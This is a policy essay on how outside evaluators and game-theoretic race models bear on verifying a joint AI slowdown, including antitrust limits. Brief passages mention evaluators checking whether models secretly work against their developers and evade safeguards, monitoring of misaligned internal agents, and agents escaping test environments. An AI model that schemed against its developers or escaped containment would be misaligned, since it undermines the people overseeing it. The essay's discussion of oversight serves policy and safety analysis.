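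Four close competitors have already accepted something like a common inspector by letting the same outside organisation assess them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within the same four weeks. The assessment examined the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies used internally, not whether any company had kept a promise to slow down.

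### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the September essay that called for a slower pace, Amodei described giving outside evaluators employee-like access as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

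Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs approval to publish.

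These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. According to one person familiar with the matter, its talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

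- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.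 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but several safety researchers think OpenAI has delivered much less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over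 time.

Somebody who wanted to report a secret training run would take a considerable risk under this rule. An evaluator relies on such people because it can't read everything. Even at Anthropic, where access is broader, six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Large banks, which Anthropic had used as its comparison, have teams of resident examiners.

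### What rivals learn from the evaluators

None of the evaluators is responsible for checking whether a company has slowed down. Apollo will assess claims such as whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion and whether its models have attempted it. Apollo could confirm all of these claims even at a company training as fast as it could. A competitor would learn that OpenAI's models were fairly safe to use internally, but not whether OpenAI was keeping a promise to wait.

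METR's October report on Anthropic measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That sort of measurement would help a rival tell whether Anthropic was slowing down, especially if METR repeated it. But the report also alarmed people in the field about how near companies might be to AI that improves itself. Competitors who had underestimated Anthropic could have read it as a reason to hurry.

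A published report may reveal a breach only after it is over. If Apollo's two reports came out two months apart, a company could start and finish a six-week training run between them. Evaluators on site might notice the run at once, but rivals would hear about it only when the evaluators were free to speak. Under an agreement to slow AI development, the inspector would need the right to warn the other members immediately. A company would probably resist that more than a report it has time to read before publication.

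Redactions are less of an obstacle for readers who trust METR. The report on the four companies states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions, so these readers can rely on a conclusion without seeing the evidence. A reader in Beijing might not trust an American non-profit that much, and a redacted report would give them little with which to check METR's conclusions.

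### Inspections that reveal too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave a general account of this difficulty in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). To agree to limit its weapons, a state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to be sure that the rival is complying. But showing that much may also reveal where a state is weak, or what an enemy should attack. If inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also endanger the state that allows them, the two sides won't agree, even when both would be better off with fewer weapons.

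Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. The trade-off therefore arose among several rivals as well as between two.

AI companies risk losing trade secrets rather than wars, at least for now. Reuters reported that they worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to competitors, and that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company considers its most valuable secrets. The overlap probably grows with the depth of the inspection:

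| What the inspector examines | Breach it could reveal | What a rival could learn from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity use at known data centres | A very large training run | The size of the computing budget |
| Records of training runs | A run disguised as routine work | Which experiments look promising |
| Code and model design | A better algorithm that needs little computing | The algorithm |

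McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less computing than outsiders assumed, which suggests that counting chips could miss an important breach. An inspector might have to examine the code and model design to catch a company advancing through better algorithms, but Anthropic keeps its models' design from METR.

The more rivals a developer has, the more it risks by allowing inspections. Suppose a joint pause is worth 8 to a developer, and it loses 2 for each rival that learns its methods. With one rival inspecting it, the developer still comes out ahead by 6. With five, it would lose 10, which is more than the pause is worth, so it would refuse. If a common inspector replaces the five rivals and has a 20 per cent chance of leaking everything to all of them, the expected loss is 2 (0.2 × 10), the same as with one rival. A trustworthy common inspector therefore matters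 much more in a race with many rivals.

The companies' precautions could weaken that advantage. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR could still send separate teams to Anthropic and OpenAI, but no evaluator would work inside both at once. Comparing the two companies might be the best way to notice that something was missing from one company's records.

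An inspector could also tell rivals only whether each developer had kept its promise. This reveals very little, but it means rivals can't judge borderline cases for themselves.

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

American companies that want to police a joint slowdown have to consider competition law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including agreements simply to restrict output, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court that saw a slowdown as a plain restriction of output would probably not accept safety as a defence. The firm thinks a promise to fund safety research together, with each company still setting its own timetable, would look very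 different.

In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies agreed to slow down on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it. Their complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A statement meant to show rivals that a company is willing to slow down can therefore also be used as evidence of a conspiracy.

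The suspicion has a precedent, which Loupia (2026) recalls in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The companies had agreed to hold back a technology, not to fix prices, and the public got dirtier air as a result.

Officials from both parties doubt that AI companies need special treatment. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson thought that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like an attempt to keep competitors out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, saw no need for an exemption either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI,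 and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before beginning.

Developers can share some kinds of information with fairly little antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats, such as the signatures of an attack and ways to defend against it. By analogy, one developer could probably warn another that a certain kind of agent tends to escape from its test environment. The statement did not cover information about output, costs or strategic plans. Competition lawyers warn against sharing that kind of information, which would include when a developer's next training run will start, how large it will be and when the developer expects to release the model. Rivals would need much of this information to verify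 a slowdown.

Stigler's theory helps explain this conflict. Secret price cuts undermine cartels, so regulators have good reason to object when competitors reveal their private plans to each other. An inspector who makes a slowdown enforceable does for AI developers what the accounting firm did for the cartel. Using an intermediary doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent appeals court rulings on pricing software, both of which depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. European Union regulators can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement.

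The legal risk of a pause depends on its design, including how firmly the companies commit to it. Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models. A looser commitment carries less legal risk but is easier to abandon, and it may include no clear promise for an inspector to check. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explores how American policy could allow joint testing and information sharing while keeping the main principles of competition law.

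Companies can still slow down separately, which the subscribers suing them don't object to. Each could announce its own pause, watch what the others do, and resume if they don't follow. But participants in laboratory markets without communication had to cooperate in roughly this way, and they sometimes succeeded in markets with two firms but never in markets with four.

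## Whether better information makes a race safer

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which rivals can behave less safely when they know more about each other. They call this an *information hazard*, meaning true information whose spread raises the expected harm. People who want inspectors inside AI companies usually expect such knowledge to make rivals behave more safely.

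### Trading safety for speed

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then uses its AI. If the winner's safety is 0.6, the AI has a 60 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

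A weaker team can therefore win by taking more risk. A team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.8 scores 0.2. A rival with capability 0.7 and safety 0.4 scores 0.3, so it wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, the amount a team loses when a rival wins instead. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

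Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with all values equally likely. A team can gain at most 1 point by cutting corners, so a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its safety level, for three levels of information.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* is μ/(*en*), capped at 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team's safety affects the risk of disaster only if that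 team wins. A team with five rivals expects to win a sixth of the time, so it has less reason to be careful than a team with one rival.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety of *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, safety depends on how far the leader is ahead of the second-place team.

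The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas at an enmity of 0.9.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1.44 | 6 teams, μ = 1.44 | 2 teams, μ = 3 | 6 teams, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 73% | 0% | 44% |
| Its own capability | 49% | 78% | 13% | 53% |
| Everyone's capability | 49% | 77% | 27% | 56% |

When μ is 1.44, nearly all the harm from information comes from teams learning about themselves rather than about their rivals. When μ is 3, learning about rivals as well raises the risk from 13 to 27 per cent with two teams, but by only 3 percentage points with six. In these examples, going from two teams to six raises the risk more than any disclosure about rivals does, and leaves less room for disclosure to raise it further.

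With two teams, public capabilities and a μ of 1.44, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 also increases the risk, from 31 to 53 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information (31 against 36 per cent), so even in this model, knowing more about rivals isn't always harmful.

When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak, reckless winner becomes less likely. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

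### How much safety a lead allows

When capabilities are public, the leader always wins, but its rivals limit how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.9. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing a safety just below 0.2. The runner-up would do so because it would then expect to get about 0.2, compared with 0.05 (0.1 × 0.5) if it let the leader win.

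The leader therefore has to lower its safety until the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. This happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, here 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. The runner-up would then get about 0.03 whether or not it overtook. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

The rule also holds for six teams. The four teams behind the runner-up would have to take even more risk to win, so they have less to gain from trying. Only the size of the lead changes, and it averages μ/(*n* + 1) with *n* teams.

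| Teams | Average lead when μ = 1.44 | Leader's safety at that lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for real companies. They give the safety at an average lead, which differs slightly from average safety. With two teams, average safety is 0.51, because a very large lead can't raise safety above 1.

When capability has an upper limit, as it does here, having more rivals can make the strongest rival's capability easier to predict. But it also brings the runner-up closer to the leader. A developer in a crowded race could therefore estimate its strongest rival's capability quite accurately and still be in more danger than a developer with a single rival it understands poorly.

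### Races that luck can decide

In that model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states to build a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon. If *k* is a state's performance (its capability minus its safety), state *i* beats state *j* with probability

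exp(*mkᵢ*) / (exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*))

Here *m* is *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, each rival has an even chance of winning. A rival with a lead of 0.3 wins 57 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 86 per cent when it is 6 and 99.8 per cent when it is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to help a state win. States that know nothing about anyone's capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own (private information). Whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities too (public information) depends on *m*. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

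Disclosure has two opposite effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, since the laggard sees little hope of catching up and the leader has room to be careful. But those who learn that they are close take less care over safety, since a little extra speed could decide the race. The balance between these effects depends on decisiveness, as a calculation from the formula shows. The calculation gives the chance that the winner causes a disaster when both capabilities are public and enmity is 0.9.

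| Leader's lead in capability | Luck matters (*m* = 5) | The better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 0% |

When two rivals are tied, each chooses a safety of 2/(*m* × enmity), up to 1. At an *m* of 5, this comes to 0.44. As *m* rises, their safety falls towards zero, because the slightest extra risk would win the race. When luck also affects who wins, they have much less reason to take that risk. Luck makes less difference when states know only their own capability, because much of the danger then comes from weak states gambling in case their rival is stronger. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information only when a race is highly decisive.

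Disclosure isn't always harmful when decisiveness is high. If the better performer always wins, the earlier formulas give the same risk, to the nearest percentage point, for private and public information at these values of μ and enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the risk under public information falls slightly once *m* goes above 20. Disclosure is much more harmful when μ is 3, as in the first table.

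It's hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one, which fits companies that keep improving similar models. They give the atomic bomb as an example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer, and the United States spent heavily on the project. In AI, a better algorithm can still let a company overtake one with more chips, which suggests that luck matters considerably.

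### Four races and what the rivals knew

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of disclosure with four historical cases.

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| **Public capabilities** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

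The Soviet Union publicly showed how advanced it was by launching the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, gave the American satellite programme priority, and the United States launched its own four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret, and no rival raced against it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and have not tried to catch up.

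The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would give up, but their fear of a missile gap led them to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by credibly sharing its real capabilities.

These cases show how the model could apply to real races, but they are a weak test of it. A country may stay out of a nuclear race because it fears retaliation or wants help with civilian nuclear power, not because it knows it is behind. If South Africa had no close competitor, its secrecy can't have calmed one. The missile case is the most useful for AI, because a boast that nobody could check left the Americans at least as worried as silence might have.

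### When rivals can respond

In both models, each competitor chooses a level of safety only once, and then the race ends. Nobody can slow down, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't. A voluntary pause would work roughly that way, so information could help it in ways these models leave out.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, *g*, slower than a firm's top speed. Once the best AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with safety research.

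The result depends on α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β, the rate at which it shrinks as the rival's capability grows. The *hazard* is the rate at which disaster tends to occur if the firms race. Firms that start level can't sustain permanent pacing when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Racing regardless of what the rival does is not an equilibrium when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. Between these limits, either outcome is possible, depending on how each firm expects the other to respond.

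Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide a new model until deployment. A firm that breaks the arrangement can build up a lead before its rival finds out, so a long enough delay makes pacing collapse when the risk is in the middle range. With a constant hazard and invented values of 2 for α, 1 for β, 0.5 for *g* and 3 for the discount rate, their formula gives a middle range from 0.5 to 1. The firms can then tolerate a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Prompt information therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough for the firms to want to slow down.

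This is compatible with the information hazard because rivals use the information differently in each case. When teams choose only once, knowing a rival's capability shows them how much risk they need to take to win. If firms can respond to each other, seeing a rival's actions lets them reward restraint and punish a breach. An inspector who confirmed that a company had stopped training, without revealing its test scores, could provide much of that benefit with less of the hazard.

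Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when another stops, none goes past a certain level of technology, however many firms there are. The argument works backwards from the last firm still running, which would rather stop at that level than go on alone. The second-last firm knows this, so it can safely stop too, and so on back to the first.

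The argument is weaker when firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. With two firms and a long enough delay, both may race until a disaster happens, because neither can count on the other to notice in time that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh don't work out the delayed case for more firms, but extra rivals would probably make stopping harder. If five rivals each notice a stop after an independent, exponentially distributed delay, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the last to notice takes on average about 2.3 times as long as a single rival would (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5).

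They also consider a firm that suspects its rival will never stop, whatever happens. The two earlier models leave out this uncertainty about the rival's intentions. Both firms race to ruin if trust is very low, and almost always stop if it is very high.

At moderate levels of trust, slightly faster detection can make a race more dangerous, even though much faster detection can make it safer. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first, so both may wait. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes safe again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end an informal pause that would otherwise have held.

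### People who fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people race against each other in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize.

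Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a player in a 60 per cent group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent risk.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers found the result in their paper's title by looking through the data afterwards.

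The strongest pattern was that people copied their rivals. When the two players were level, a player who had just chosen safety had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if their rival had just done so.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safety, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, a larger lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice.

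The rules may also have encouraged laggards to gamble. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was losing had little to lose by taking more risks. In a real AI race, a laggard that caused a disaster might lose much that it would have kept if the leader had won safely.

Both players could always see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment can't show whether hiding this information would have made them safer. It does suggest that people respond to what they see a rival do, so a developer that publicly cuts corners on safety might lead others to follow, even if its capability stays secret. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, so it doesn't show how people would react to extra rivals.

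### A pause when nobody knows who would win

A pause may be easier to agree on when nobody is sure how to build the technology. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In their model, a state that races moves faster than one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

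Their measure of *technological uncertainty*, σ, is roughly the inverse of decisiveness. A small lead in capability nearly settles the race when σ is low, but when σ is high, luck matters more and a state gains less by racing.

The states also weigh how bad a catastrophe would be against the benefit of winning safely. The table uses the paper's formulas for two equally capable states and assumes that the loser of a safe race gets nothing. A figure of 2 means that pausing makes sense if a catastrophe would be at least twice as bad as a safe win would be good.

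| A state prefers to pause if | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| its rival also pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| its rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

Doubling the two states' shared uncertainty about the technology makes both kinds of pause much easier to sustain. This agrees with what Emery-Xu and colleagues found about decisiveness, but the result does not cover the states' uncertainty about each other.

The model also gives reason to doubt that rivals will calm down when they know they are far apart, because knowing it is behind may give the laggard a reason to race. With a lead of 0.3 and σ at 0.1, the leader is willing to pause if the laggard does. But the laggard prefers to race against a paused leader unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as winning would be good. Racing raises its chance of winning from about 5 to 18 per cent and adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk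 of catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues treat the capability gap as known. Citing Armstrong and colleagues, they conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain and that additional states would make a pause harder to sustain. The first conjecture looks doubtful when luck plays a large part, because Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information in that case.

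### Attacking a rival before it is too late

A government that can't see what its rival is building may attack instead of racing. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied states that can invest in weapons that would quickly shift the balance of power. If everyone can see the investment, peace prevails. The state that wants to arm knows its adversary would attack before the weapons were ready, so it doesn't try. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to finish the weapons before its adversary finds out. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that any weapon exists.

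Suspicion alone could lead to war. Suppose a preventive attack would do a government 3 units of harm and a rival's secret weapon would do it 10. The government would attack if it thought the rival was more than 30 per cent likely to be building one. A rival with no weapons programme would have good reason to prove this, but might be unable to.

Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals for the United States and China to sustain cooperation on AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this threat would be more dangerous if either side could hide a major project. One side might then attack because of a mistaken estimate, and it might not know which data centres to target.

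Extra rivals don't necessarily make such an attack more likely. If the costs are the same and each of five rivals has an independent 10 per cent chance of building a secret weapon, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is doing so. But the 10 per cent chance for any one rival is too low to justify attacking it. With only one rival, all the suspicion falls on it. A government with five rivals might feel less safe overall and still have less reason to attack any of them.

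In other models, uncertainty can also prevent such wars. Bas and Schub argue in *Peaceful Uncertainty* that earlier models predict too many wars because they leave out states' doubts about how power will shift. A state with these doubts feels less pressure to use a sudden advantage immediately. Bas and Schub report support for this argument in data on power shifts and wars between states.

*Hedging for Better Bets* considers a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising one is hostile. If the declining state contains the rising one to a limited extent, short of war, the rising state gains less by faking friendliness. Its cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, and the declining state has less reason to attack. The drawback is that some competition continues even between states with compatible goals. An American policy of restricting chip sales while negotiating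 with China could work similarly if China saw the policy as limited.

### Assumptions that matter for AI

The original race model and Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of it both take the level of information as given. Real developers choose what to reveal, so what they disclose could differ a lot from what would make the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying voluntary disclosure and spying as the next step.

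In these two models, each team's capability is also independent of the others'. AI companies use similar methods and chips, which probably keeps their capabilities closer together. If half the range of capability were common to everyone, the average lead with two teams and a μ of 1.44 would fall from 0.48 to 0.24, and the leader's safety at that lead would fall from 0.53 to 0.27. In the public case, a race among similar companies could therefore be more dangerous than the original figures suggest, even with only two companies.

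The loser's safety may matter too, since companies that lose one stage of the AI race go on releasing models. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version in which the loser also contributes to the overall risk. If the winner and loser contribute equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nobody's capability choose only 55 per cent of the safety they would otherwise have chosen, unless they were already at the maximum. Each state's precautions slow only that state, but it gets only part of the benefit.

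Most of the models have just two players. One of these, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), acknowledges that the real race may include more companies and smaller states. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model any number of firms. They find that dividing the same total resources among more firms raises the risk of disaster, because each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed rather than safety. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects that success would leave it worse off. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

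More rivals can thus make a race more dangerous even if the developers know as much about each other as before, so more corner-cutting in a crowded race would not show that they knew less.

The original model gives every team the same enmity towards every other, which poorly describes companies divided between two countries. The argument for the leader's safety still works if enmities differ, but the leader has to divide its lead over each rival by that rival's enmity and use the smallest result. Suppose an American leader is 0.2 ahead of another American company with an enmity of 0.4, and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese company with an enmity of 1. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.4, so the Chinese company limits the leader's safety even though it is twice as far behind. Publishing everyone's test scores would reveal the two leads but not the two enmities, which the leader would also need to know to decide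 how careful it could be.
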